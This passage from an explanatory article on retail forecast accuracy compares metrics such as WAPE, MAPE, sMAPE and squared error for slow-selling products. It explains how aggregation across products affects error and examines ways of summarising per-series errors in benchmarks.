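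Absolute error often failed this test. Dividing their mean absolute errors by average demand gives these WAPEs:

| Simulated demand | Croston variant | Exponential smoothing | All-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of periods, one unit | 158% | 160% | 100% |
| 50% of periods, one unit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% of periods, lumpy | 160% | 163% | 100% |
| 50% of periods, lumpy | 118% | 123% | 100% |
| 50% of periods, one unit, in streaks | 100% | 84% | 100% |

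The all-zero forecast came first in three of the five comparisons. The second row is practically a tie because when half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, every forecast between 0 and 1 has the same expected absolute error. The median absolute error was even less useful, because the all-zero forecast came first in all five simulations with a score of zero. MAPE calculated without the zero periods never ranked the all-zero forecast first, since a forecast of zero always scores 100%, but in two simulations it ranked exponential smoothing ahead of Croston's method.

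Squared error ranked the methods in the expected order in the first four simulations. In the fifth, exponential smoothing had a lower squared error than Croston's method (0.245 versus 0.264), which Prestwich and colleagues counted as another failure of the metric. But this ranking seems to have been correct, because demand in that simulation came in streaks. A sale on one day raised the chance of a sale the next day from 50% to 70%, and exponential smoothing picks up some of this pattern. Its squared error was even slightly lower than the 0.25 that would come from forecasting the exact long-run average of 0.5 every time.

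They proposed replacing actual sales in any error formula with the underlying mean of the process that generated them. A forecast then gets no credit for matching the zeros, and the divisor in a percentage error is zero only if that mean is zero. In the first simulation, this version of MAPE was 16% for Croston's method, 37% for exponential smoothing and 100% for the all-zero forecast. All the mean-based metrics they tested ranked the forecasts in the expected order in every simulation.

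Mean-based metrics are harder to apply to real products, because the underlying mean is known only in a simulation. In the 2014 journal version, Prestwich and colleagues added 24 months of data on 8,727 spare parts from an Irish company. At first, the mean-based metrics often ranked exponential smoothing above Croston's method, which they attributed to large changes in demand between the first and second years. They then removed every part whose average demand had changed by more than a factor of three, which left 2,202 parts.

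Even for those parts, one of the mean-based metrics ranked exponential smoothing first when the mean was assumed constant, but gave the expected order when a trend was fitted. The ordinary absolute error again ranked the all-zero forecast first, with 0.62 times the naive forecast's error, compared with 0.97 times for the best version of Croston's method.

Estimating the underlying mean is also much the same task as forecasting, so an analyst who estimates it with a moving average will favour forecasters that behave like one. Squared error largely avoids this problem. By the formula given earlier, its expected value is the forecast's squared distance from the true mean plus a variance that is the same for all forecasters. With enough data, it therefore ranks forecasts by their distance from the true mean without anyone having to estimate that mean.

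A zero forecast can still beat other forecasts on squared error. Prestwich and colleagues cite a 2009 study of air force spare parts by Teunter and Duncan, in which the all-zero forecast beat exponential smoothing on both root mean squared error and absolute error. This can happen when the other forecasts are so erratic that they are typically further from the true mean than zero is.

### Multiplying every M5 forecast by zero

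Real retail forecasts show how strongly sMAPE can reward forecasts of zero. Some M5 competitors multiplied all their forecasts by a constant, or "magic number", to improve their scores. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, tested how much such a number could help. They tried 500 multipliers between 0 and 2 on leading entries' forecasts and kept the one with the lowest error over the test period.

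Under sMAPE, the best single multiplier for forecasts of individual products in individual stores was zero for every method, even though these methods were entries to a major forecasting competition. Multiplying by zero turned every forecast into zero, so the methods could no longer be ranked.

On a day without sales, sMAPE is 200% for any positive forecast and 0 for a forecast of exactly zero. Replacing every forecast with zero therefore removes the error on those days but raises it to 200% on all others. In the Poisson example with a mean of 0.5, forecasting zero gives an sMAPE of 79%, compared with 153% for forecasting the true mean. Multiplying the forecasts by a very small positive number instead of zero would bring nearly all errors close to 200%.

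The result depends on how the software treats cells where both forecast and sales are zero. *Phorecaster365* calls for an explicit rule for these cells. If the software left them out, the all-zero forecast would score 200%, the worst possible result.

### When a low forecast is right

A forecast below the mean can be appropriate. In a commentary, Kolassa stresses that the right summary of the distribution depends on the decision. Rostami-Tabar advises forecasters to work out which summary the decision needs, then pick a metric that rewards it, before they build any model. Tichy and colleagues interpret absolute error in business terms as the average number of units left over or missing when a planner orders the median.

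Suppose a café sells a cake that it must throw away at closing time, and demand averages 0.5 a day, as in the Poisson example. If the café bakes one cake each day, it sells the cake on 39% of days and wastes it on 61%. If a wasted cake costs as much as a sale earns, the café should bake none, as the median forecast of zero suggests. WAPE is then a reasonable metric, and Prestwich and colleagues' rule that the all-zero forecast must come last would be wrong for this café.

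The same forecast would be a bad guide for a hardware shop selling a hinge at the same rate. Running out loses a sale, but an extra hinge costs little because it can be sold next week. The shop needs a figure higher than the median to decide how many to stock, and the mean to estimate how many it will sell in a year.

A decision that calls for the (−1)-median is harder to find. MAPE would measure a company's costs only if a one-unit error cost five times as much on a day with two sales as on a day with ten. Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance which metric will apply, or asking them for a specific summary and using a metric that rewards it. Under the second option, a company that asks for average sales would score the forecasts by squared error.

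## Why can the same forecasts look bad by product and good in total?

When a company adds up forecasts and sales across products, errors in opposite directions cancel. For coherent forecasts, WAPE is therefore never higher for the company total than at the product level, however accurate the forecasts are. Cancellation lowers WAPE much more for some forecasts than for others, so the forecast with the lowest WAPE by product can have the highest WAPE in total.

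### Why merging never raises WAPE

The proof uses the *triangle inequality*, the rule that the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. If one forecast is 3 units too high and another is 2 too low, their sum is wrong by 1 unit, while their absolute errors add up to 5.

Let $f_c$ and $y_c$ be the forecast and sales of cell $c$, and let $F_g$ and $Y_g$ be their sums over a group $g$, as before. Because the forecasts are coherent, the group's error is the sum of its cells' errors, so

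$$|F_g-Y_g|=\Big|\sum_{c\in g}(f_c-y_c)\Big|\le\sum_{c\in g}|f_c-y_c|$$

Adding this up over all groups and dividing by total sales gives WAPE over groups on the left and WAPE over cells on the right. Total sales are the same on both sides, so WAPE over groups cannot be higher than WAPE over cells. The two are equal only if no group contains both positive and negative errors. This holds for merging days into weeks as well as products into categories.

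The rule that aggregation can't increase WAPE doesn't apply to two groupings that cut across each other, such as stores and categories, where either can have the higher WAPE. It also doesn't apply if a separate model forecasts the total, since that model can be wrong even when every product forecast is right.

In practice, MAPE usually falls when products are merged. For the online retailer Cdiscount, *Hierarchical robust aggregation of sales forecasts at aggregated levels in e-commerce* reports a MAPE of about 30% for 3,004 narrow product groups and about 20% across all the levels it covers. But MAPE can also rise. Suppose one product sells 100 units against a forecast of 150, and another sells exactly the 10 units forecast. Their percentage errors average 25%, but the error of their total is about 45%.

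A guide from the software vendor RELEX gives an example with a larger gap. The MAPE is 3% for a product group's summed sales and 33% when averaged over its products. Cancellation explains only part of that gap, because averaging MAPEs also gives small products the same weight as large ones. RELEX considers both figures correct, but for different decisions. The 3% is useful for planning how many workers a distribution centre needs to pick orders, but it would mislead a store that restocks product by product.

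### A thousand slow products

Suppose a retailer has 1,000 products whose daily sales are independent and Poisson-distributed, each with a mean of 0.5 units. One forecaster predicts zero for every product, and another predicts the true mean. The sum of independent Poisson variables is also Poisson, so the formula for the lowest WAPE of a mean forecast gives the second forecaster's expected error at every level of aggregation.

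| Products merged into each group | Mean daily sales of a group | WAPE of the all-zero forecast | WAPE of the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 121% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 74% |
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 35% |
| 100 | 50 | 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 3.6% |

By product and day, the all-zero forecast has a lower percentage error than the true mean. For the daily total, it is still wrong by 100%, while the true mean is wrong by only 3.6%. Merging products doesn't reduce the all-zero forecast's percentage error because it is never too high, so it has no overestimates to offset its underestimates. The true mean already has the lower error when the retailer merges products in pairs.

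### Noise that averages out and biases that cancel

Each forecast's error is its bias plus noise. Noise is the gap between the product's true mean sales and what customers bought that day. Both bias and noise can shrink when products are added together, but for different reasons.

If the noise is independent across products, the standard deviation of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of products, while total sales grow in proportion to that number. With a hundred times as many products, the noise is therefore ten times smaller relative to sales. This cancellation is harmless, and a planner who needs only the total can rely on it.

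Biases cancel only if some forecasts are too high and others too low. Suppose a third forecaster predicts 0.75 units a day for half of the 1,000 products and 0.25 for the other half, although every product averages 0.5. The forecasts still add up to the correct total of 500 units a day.

| Level | WAPE with 0.5 for every product | WAPE with 0.75 for half and 0.25 for half |
|---|---|---|
| Product, by day | 121% | 121% |
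| Product, over 28 days | 21% | 51% |
| Total, by day | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Total, over 28 days | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The total doesn't show that every product forecast is wrong by half. A store that used these forecasts to order four weeks' stock would get 21 units of some products and 7 of others, when it needs about 14 of each. It would have too much of the first group and run out of the second.

WAPE by product and day doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 132% for products whose forecasts are too high and 111% for those whose forecasts are too low, and the average is 121%, the same as for the correct forecasts. The biases show up only when each product's sales are summed over a longer period, because much of the daily noise then averages out while the bias remains.

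Biases in the same direction don't cancel when forecasts are added together. If every forecast is 10% too high, WAPE by product and day rises only from 121% to 123%, but the error of the daily total rises from 3.6% to 10%. A bias that all products share is therefore much easier to detect in the total. RELEX warns that even a 2% bias can tie up money in excess stock when it repeats across many stores.

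The textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* has an example with three simulated products, one with a trend, one with a seasonal pattern and one with neither. It compares three ways of making coherent forecasts. Bottom-up forecasting forecasts each product and adds the results, while top-down forecasting forecasts the total and splits it by past shares. *Reconciliation* forecasts every level separately and then adjusts all the forecasts until they add up. Adding the products' mean absolute errors gives the following comparison:

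| Method | Errors of the three products, added up | Error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 365 | 340 |
| Top-down | 521 | 206 |
| Reconciliation | 277 | 220 |

The top-down method did best for the total and worst for the products. It forecast a flat line for every product and so missed the trend and the seasonal pattern, but 60% of its product errors cancelled in the total, compared with only 7% for bottom-up forecasting. These figures come from a single simulated test year, so they are weak evidence of which method is better in general.

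### When products sell together

The fall from 121% to 3.6% depends on independent sales. If $n$ products each have mean sales $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their total relative to its mean is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With no correlation, this shrinks towards zero as the number of products grows. With any positive correlation, it levels off at $(\sigma/\mu)\sqrt{\rho}$, and if the products are perfectly correlated, it doesn't fall at all.

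Even a tiny correlation between products' sales can make the error of a large total much bigger. Suppose that each day the weather raises or lowers the mean sales of all 1,000 products by the same percentage, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%. The correlation between any two products is then only about 0.02, and WAPE by product and day barely changes, from 121% to 122%. But the error of the daily total rises from 3.6% to about 16%. With 10,000 products, it would still be about 16%, compared with 1.1% if their sales were independent.

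An analyst looking at individual products would hardly notice such a correlation. If the forecaster could predict the weather's effect perfectly, the error of the total would return to about 3.6%. Modelling shared causes such as weather, holidays and promotions can therefore make the forecast of a total much more accurate while barely improving the product-level WAPE.

### Do forecasts have to add up?

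In the 1,000-product example, the median minimises expected absolute error, and it is zero for each product but 500 for the total. A thousand zeros don't add up to 500, so no set of coherent forecasts can have the lowest possible WAPE at both levels. Under MAPE without zero-sales days, the product forecasts add up to too much instead of too little, because the best forecast is 1 for each product, or 1,000 in all, but 499 for the total.

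In *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, Kolassa argues that most common metrics conflict with coherence in this way. Squared error doesn't, because the mean minimizes it in expectation, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the series are correlated. Medians, which minimize expected absolute error, usually don't add up unless the distributions are symmetric, and neither do the (−1)-medians that minimize expected MAPE.

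He illustrates this with two series that each follow the Gamma(2,1) distribution described earlier. The last three columns of the table give the best forecast of their total for different correlations between them.

| Metric | Best forecast for each series | Sum of the two forecasts | Best total, uncorrelated | Best total, correlation 0.78 | Best total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
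| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

With uncorrelated series, the MAPE-optimal forecast of the total is almost twice the sum of the MAPE-optimal forecasts for the two series. A negative correlation makes the total less variable, so its optimal forecast is closer to the mean of 4 and further from the sum of the separate forecasts. A positive correlation leaves the total almost as skewed as the separate series, so the gap is smaller. For forecasts that minimize absolute error, the gap is between 2% and 14%.

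Kolassa writes that MAPE-optimal forecasts are "never coherent", which is slightly too strong. If one product always sold exactly twice as many units as another, their MAPE-optimal forecasts would add up to the MAPE-optimal forecast for their total. But real products don't sell in fixed proportions, so this exception doesn't matter in practice.

Kolassa's commentary was a reply to *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2023), a practical guide for researchers and companies. Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes argue that hierarchical forecasts bring new evaluation problems because of the structure of the hierarchy and how people use the forecasts. Their guide covers differences in scale and units, intermittent series, the forecast horizon, the need for several test periods, and decisions with several objectives. Kolassa quotes them as calling "the requirement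 for coherent forecasts" a key characteristic of the field. By his account, they don't recommend MAPE, but one of their recommendations endorses measures based on absolute error, such as WAPE.

The two sides disagree on whether point forecasts always have to add up and whether absolute error is a suitable way to score forecasts that do, but not on MAPE. Kolassa thinks point forecasts don't always have to add up, and he accepts absolute error for those that do only if the distributions are symmetric. He also finds most of the other side's arguments convincing, though he thinks many apply equally to unrelated series.

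Coherence has practical benefits. *Forecasting hierarchies* points out that if separate forecasts guide daily and weekly decisions, those decisions won't fit together. A later review, *Forecast reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2024), describes coherence as "a desirable condition". But absolute error still isn't a good way to score coherent forecasts of slow-selling products, because it ranks a forecast of zero for every product above the true means.

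The dispute matters much less for fast sellers, because their mean and median are usually close. The conflict is greatest for daily sales by product and store, whose distributions, Kolassa notes, are not symmetric.

### Stock levels shouldn't add up

Kolassa compares asking for coherent MAPE-optimal forecasts to asking for coherent quantile forecasts, which few statisticians would do. A 95% quantile forecast is a level that sales stay at or below with a probability of at least 95%. That level is 2 units a day for each of the 1,000 products, and these levels add up to 2,000. For total sales, the level is only about 537, because the products won't all have high sales on the same day. A central warehouse holding 2,000 units would have almost four times what it needs for one day. *Forecasting hierarchies* explains that a warehouse needs less safety stock than the stores it supplies need in total.

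Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, measured this gap in Australian tourism data. They forecast quarterly overnight trips in 76 regions from 28 starting dates, then compared the sum of the regional 95% quantiles with the 95% quantile of the national total. The typical difference was 1.6 times the width of the national 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. In their mathematical analysis, the gap for normally distributed forecasts shrinks as the series become more dependent and vanishes when they move together perfectly.

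Summed quantiles can also be too low, especially for very slow products. In another of Hu and Kang's examples, two independent products each have a 4% chance of selling one unit. The 95% quantile of each is zero, but the chance that at least one sells is 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of their total is one unit.

Hu and Kang argue that people should say whether the possible outcomes, the reported forecasts or the decisions have to add up. In one example, they use six methods that all make the figures for two stores add up to 85 units, but the first store's figure ranges from 27.5 to 51.1. When the figures are used to allocate stock, the worst method has an expected cost 61% higher than the best.

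### Squared error or a joint distribution

Kolassa recommends scoring point forecasts that must add up by squared error, its square root, or a weighted sum of squared errors over the series. In the 1,000-product example, squared error favors the true mean over the all-zero forecast both by product and in total. The expected squared error per product and day is 0.5 for the true mean and 0.75 for the all-zero forecast. For the daily total, the corresponding values are 500 and 250,500.

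This agreement applies to the best possible forecast, but under squared error flawed forecasts can still rank differently by product and in total. The forecaster with 0.75 for half the products and 0.25 for the other half scores 0.5625 by product and 500 in total, while one whose forecasts are all 10% too high scores 0.5025 and 3,000. The first is better for planning the company's total volume, and the second is better for stocking its shelves. Squared error removes the reward for forecasting below the mean, but the company still has to decide which level matters.

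A company could also look for the coherent forecasts with the lowest possible MAPE, accepting that they won't be the best at each level separately. Kolassa acknowledges this is mathematically possible, but says wanting it shows "a deep confusion about what we want".

He would rather forecasters predicted a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of sales across the products. Forecasters can then draw many scenarios from this distribution. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) describes a scenario as one draw that contains the future sales of every series in the hierarchy. In each scenario, product sales add up exactly to the total.

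The company can then choose the summary each decision needs. For the 1,000 products, a store manager could use the 95% quantile of 2 units to stock a shelf, and the finance department could use the mean of 500 units for the whole company. The product quantiles don't sum to the company mean, but both come from the same scenarios. *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series* (Bertani, Jensen and Satopää, 2025) takes a similar approach by modelling all the bottom-level series together and summing the results.

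Joint distributions are harder to build and score than point forecasts. Kolassa wrote in 2022 that measures for scoring them were still at an early stage. He named two candidates, the energy score and the variogram score, which compare the whole predicted distribution with the actual combination of sales. The logarithmic score is a common choice for a single series, but it is unsafe in a hierarchy because a distribution whose totals don't add up can score better than the correct one.

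## Why can the mean and the median of per-series errors pick different winners?

After choosing a metric and a hierarchy level, a company still has one error per series, often thousands in total, and has to reduce them to one number. The mean depends heavily on the largest errors, while the median depends only on those in the middle. A method that does well on most products and terribly on a few can therefore have a lower median error than its rival but a higher mean error.

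### Five products and two methods

Suppose a company computes the WAPE of two forecasting methods for each of five products over a test period.

| Method | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 | Product 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 12% | 14% | 15% | 400% | 90.2% | 14% |
| Y | 30% | 31% | 32% | 33% | 34% | 32% | 32% |

X is more accurate for four of the five products, and its median error is less than half of Y's. But product 5 alone makes X's mean almost three times as high as Y's.

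The mean and the median don't depend on how much each product sells, but pooled WAPE does. If product 5 sells 1 unit and the others sell 100 each, X has the lower pooled WAPE, at 13.7% against 31.5% for Y, which matches the median's ranking. If product 5 sells 1,000 units and the others sell 1 each, Y has the lower pooled WAPE, at 34% against 398% for X, which matches the mean's ranking. When the other four products sell equal amounts, Y has the lower pooled WAPE once product 5 makes up about 4.9% of total sales.

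### Pooled WAPE is a weighted mean

Let $S_i$ be the total sales of series $i$ over the test period and $W_i$ its WAPE. The absolute errors of that series add up to $S_iW_i$, so

$$\text{pooled WAPE}=\frac{\sum_i S_iW_i}{\sum_i S_i}=\sum_i\frac{S_i}{S}\,W_i,\qquad S=\sum_i S_i$$

Pooled WAPE is therefore the mean of the per-series WAPEs, weighted by sales. The simple mean $\bar W$ gives every series the same weight instead. With $\bar S$ for average sales per series, the two are related by

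$$\text{pooled WAPE}=\bar W+\frac{\text{Cov}(S_i,W_i)}{\bar S}$$

Slow sellers usually have higher WAPEs, which makes the covariance between sales volume and WAPE negative and the simple mean higher than pooled WAPE. A large gap between the simple mean and pooled WAPE may only mean that the company has many products that hardly sell.

The identity holds only if every series has some sales. In the first example, product A has a WAPE of 15% and product B has a WAPE of 100%, and their weighted contributions add up to 19.0%. The pooled WAPE is 23.8% because it also includes the two units of error on product C, which sold nothing. C has no WAPE of its own, so a mean or median of per-series WAPEs leaves it out.

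### What is wrong with each summary

Small divisors produce a few enormous ratios, and the mean is sensitive to them. In some cases the mean isn't finite. If a divisor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, one divided by it has a median of 2, but it exceeds 10 with a probability of 10%, 100 with a probability of 1%, and so on. Each tenfold range above 1, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean is infinite. The average of any sample of such ratios is still finite, but it tends to rise as the sample grows.

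*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* raises this objection to averaging ratios of one forecast's error to another's. The problem is less extreme for sales in whole units. A product that sells at all sells at least one unit, so the mean of per-series WAPEs is finite, but a few slow sellers can still determine it.

The median has the opposite problem. If X's error on product 5 were 40,000% instead of 400%, its median would still be 14%. Medians for separate groups also can't be combined into a median for the whole company, and they can even point the wrong way:

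| Products | X's errors | Y's errors | X's median | Y's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 9%, 10%, 48% | 10%, 11%, 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Department 2 | 48%, 50%, 60% | 13%, 51%, 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Both | all six | all six | 48% | 12.5% |

X has the lower median in each department, but its company-wide median is almost four times Y's. This reversal can't happen with means, because the company-wide mean is the average of the department means, weighted by the number of products.

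### Planners who made forecasts better and worse

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, found such a conflict at a European manufacturer of household and personal care products. Its planners had changed 4,779 monthly computer forecasts by hand. These changes raised the MAPE from 47.9% to 56.9% but lowered the median absolute percentage error from 25.0% to 20.0%, so a manager deciding whether the planners should continue would have reached opposite conclusions from the two measures. Both figures summarise all product-months together instead of one error per product, but the cause of the disagreement is the same.

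The planners improved 57% of the forecasts they changed. When they lowered a forecast, both the median error and the MAPE fell. When they raised one, the median error fell from 25.5% to 20.7%, but the MAPE rose from 38.9% to 61.5%. Their worst upward changes typically came in months when sales turned out low, and dividing by those low sales inflated the percentage errors further.

Skewed errors don't always change the ranking, because competing methods often fail on the same series. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) compared 25 methods on monthly transaction values for 1,887 customers of a marketplace for field technicians. They divided each method's error by that of a simple seasonal forecast. The mean of these scaled errors was well above the median for every method, but the marketplace's own method ranked 23rd by the mean and 22nd by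 the median.

First place depended on the measure. A neural network called DeepAR had the lowest mean, the pretrained model TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest median, and IMAPA, a method for intermittent series, had the best average rank. But the gaps between them were tiny (the two medians were 0.519 and 0.523), so the data are weak evidence about which of the three is best and much stronger evidence that all three beat the company's method.

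### Trimming and capping

Analysts who want a compromise between the mean and the median can drop or cap the most extreme errors. The next table shows several summaries of the same ten errors.

| Summary | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.2% | 32% |
| Median | 14% | 32% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest error | 13.7% | 32% |
| Mean with errors capped at 100% | 30.2% | 32% |
| Mean rank | 1.2 | 1.8 |
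| Share of products with the lower error | 80% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of the error relative to the other method | 0.79 | 1.27 |

X comes out ahead in every row but the first. Those six summaries all ignore or limit the size of X's error on product 5, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence for X.

The result can depend on an arbitrary setting. With a cap of 100%, X has the lower mean, but with any cap above 109%, Y does. Davydenko and Fildes found a similar problem when they divided each absolute error by the product's average sales and averaged the results. The planners' changes raised this average from 0.36 to 0.37, but after a 5% trim, the changes lowered it from 0.33 to 0.31.

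They add that a trimmed mean of skewed errors is a biased estimate of the ordinary mean, and that the bias depends on both the percentage trimmed and the number of observations. Figures from two departments of different sizes may therefore not be comparable, even if both trim the same percentage.

### Ranks and win shares

To compute a mean rank, an analyst ranks the methods on each series and averages each method's ranks. With two methods and no ties, a method's mean rank is 2 minus the share of series it wins, so X's win share of 0.8 gives it a mean rank of 1.2. Both summaries work for any metric and any scale, and no single series can dominate them. However, they ignore the size of a loss, so an error of 35% on product 5 would have counted against X as much as one of 400%.

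With more than two methods, a method's mean rank also depends on which others are included. Suppose four poor methods with an error of 50% on every product join the comparison. Y's mean rank stays at 1.8, because all four do worse than Y on every product. But all four beat X on product 5, so X drops from second to sixth there and its mean rank rises to 2.0. Y now wins, although neither method's forecasts have changed.

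In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) replayed the history of four public leaderboards, most of which compare pretrained forecasting models. They looked for pairs of methods in the top ten that swapped places although nobody had rerun either one. New entries reversed 43 such pairs, in 31 of 226 updates, under rules based on ranks or wins, and none under rules that use only a method's own scores.

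Most of these pairs were already close. On GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard with 128 entries, neighbours in the top ten were typically 0.91 rank places apart, but its 28 datasets were only enough to reliably detect differences of about 6.8 places. The choice of other entrants therefore matters mostly when the data couldn't separate the methods anyway.

### Geometric means of relative errors

A *relative error* divides a method's error on a series by a benchmark's error on the same series. If both errors are WAPEs, the sales cancel, so small sales no longer inflate the ratio. But the ordinary mean of these ratios can make each of two methods look far worse than the other. X's errors are on average 2.7 times as large as Y's when Y is the benchmark, and Y's are on average 2.0 times as large as X's when X is the benchmark.

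The geometric mean solves this by multiplying the $n$ ratios and taking the $n$th root, so that halving one error and doubling another cancel out. X's relative error is then 0.79 and Y's is 1/0.79, or 1.27. Davydenko and Fildes recommend the *average relative mean absolute error*:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i},\qquad r_i=\frac{\text{MAE of the method on series }i}{\text{MAE of the benchmark on series }i}$$

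Here $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for series $i$, and MAE is the mean absolute error. The result for the planners was 0.90 with the computer forecasts as the benchmark, an average improvement of 10%. Trimming 5% of the series changed the result only to 0.89.

The order of averaging affects the score. An older version takes the geometric mean of the ratios of individual errors, without averaging within each series first. Davydenko and Fildes simulated two methods with the same error variance, one of which made mostly small errors and a few very large ones. The older version gave that method a score of 0.69 relative to the other, an apparent advantage of 31%. Averaging within each series first makes this distortion negligible when each series has more than four forecasts.

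With the geometric mean, small gains on several series can still outweigh a very large error on one. Y would have the lower geometric mean only if X's error on product 5 exceeded 1,325%.

Zero errors are a more practical difficulty. If a method forecasts one series perfectly, its ratio for that series is zero, which makes the geometric mean across all series zero. If the benchmark forecasts a series perfectly, the ratio is infinite or undefined. Only about 1% of the manufacturer's individual forecasts had no error, but zero errors are much more common for slow-selling products, because a forecast of zero is perfect whenever a product sells nothing during the test.

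For products that sell 0.1 units a day, this happens in 6% of 28-day periods. If the analyst drops the products without sales, the all-zero forecast has an AvgRelMAE of about 0.51 relative to a forecast of the true mean. If the analyst keeps them and replaces each zero ratio with 0.01, the AvgRelMAE is about 0.40. The choice of 0.01 is arbitrary, and it makes a useless forecast look even better than absolute error already does.

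Such limits are common. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, restricts each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. *This Time is Different* (2025) presents BOOM, a benchmark built from computer monitoring data in which some series are constant for long stretches and models can reach zero error. BOOM uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every score before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. Neither method was designed for a portfolio in which hundreds of products sell nothing.

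### The debate of 1992

In 1992 the International Journal of Forecasting published two papers, with several commentaries, on how to compare forecasting methods across many series. A cautionary example came from the M-competition, a 1982 contest with 1,001 series. One researcher had declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error. The statistician Chris Chatfield then showed that just five of the series almost entirely determined that ranking.

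In *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) drew samples of about 20 series from the contest's data and ranked 11 to 13 methods on each sample. They calculated rank stability, the average correlation between an error measure's rankings on different samples. They also correlated each measure's ranking with a consensus ranking of all six measures.

| Measure | Rank stability | Correlation with the consensus |
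|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Median of relative errors | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The share of wins was the most stable measure but had one of the lowest correlations with the consensus, probably because it ignores the size of the errors. For percentage errors, the median was no more stable than the mean, which surprised Armstrong and Collopy.

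In their results, switching from the mean to the median changed the ranking of methods more than changing what the error was divided by. On 90 annual series, the rankings by mean and median percentage error had a correlation of 0.73, while the rankings by median percentage error and median relative error had a correlation of 0.96. But this is one comparison of 11 methods on economic and demographic series, and slow-selling products could behave differently.

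Armstrong and Collopy recommended the geometric mean of relative errors for tuning a model, because medians barely react to small improvements. For choosing between methods, they preferred the median relative error with few series and the median percentage error with many. The other paper, by Robert Fildes, also favoured a geometric mean, but computed from squared errors. Davydenko and Fildes later pointed out that the two geometric means are identical, because the squares and square roots cancel.

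The commentators published alongside Armstrong and Collopy's reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992), were less sure that forecasters needed a robust summary. Stephen Taylor objected that extreme price changes in finance are real and expensive, so dropping them would be dubious. The error on product 5 is also real and expensive if the company actually bought five times what it could sell. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy considered the search for one best measure "doomed to failure" and wanted forecasters to study the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes.

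Armstrong and Collopy replied that people who have many measures tend to pick those that confirm what they already believe, as some had done after the M-competition. They advised researchers to choose and justify a measure before seeing the results. This prevents a proponent of method X from choosing the median after seeing that it favors X, although it doesn't settle which summary is right.

### Current benchmarks

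The disagreement continues in benchmarks from 2025 and 2026. Shchur and colleagues publish both a win rate and a score based on the geometric mean of relative errors. They acknowledge that the win rate ignores the size of differences and changes when new models are added. On GIFT-Eval, Sikder and Pillutla counted the leader and all entries that the data couldn't distinguish from it. This group had 3 members by mean rank and 17 by geometric mean.

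In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) argue for the ordinary mean of scaled scores. They simulated 100,000 test sets of 28 values and compared two forecasts of the 99% quantile, one from the correct distribution and one from a distribution that was 15% too narrow. They penalized a value above the forecast 99 times as heavily as one the same distance below it.

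The correct forecast had the lower mean penalty, but the forecast that was too low had the better mean rank and median. About half of such test sets contain no value above either forecast, and in those the lower forecast always scores better. It also wins some test sets in which a value is only slightly above it, so it wins 58% overall. It receives its large penalties in the other test sets, and ranks and medians give those penalties too little weight. With 100 values per test set, the correct forecast scored better on all the summaries.

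Corani and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they compared two models on 30,490 M5 product-store series. The same model had the lower mean error with each of three scaling factors, all computed from the training data.

Their case for the mean is convincing for errors scaled this way, because the divisor is fixed before the test begins. It doesn't extend to the mean of per-series WAPEs, because WAPE divides by sales in the test period. As the example of the 1,000 new products showed, averaging those ratios can reward forecasts far below the mean.

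### The question behind each summary

Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, ask for both pooled WAPE and an average over series, and say that the average describes a typical series. With skewed errors it may describe none of them. X's mean is 90.2%, but four of its errors are at most 15% and the other is 400%. The summaries have more exact meanings than that:

| Question | Summary |
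|---|---|
| How large were all the errors together, compared with total sales? | Pooled WAPE |
| What is the expected error for a product picked at random? | Mean of per-series WAPEs |
| What error do half of the products stay below? | Median of per-series WAPEs |
| What is the average error, leaving out the extremes? | Trimmed mean |
| On what share of products does one method beat the other? | Win share |
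| What place does a method typically take among these entrants? | Mean rank |
| By what factor does a method typically change a product's error? | Geometric mean of relative errors |

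## How did the M5 accuracy competition score point forecasts, and why not by percentages?

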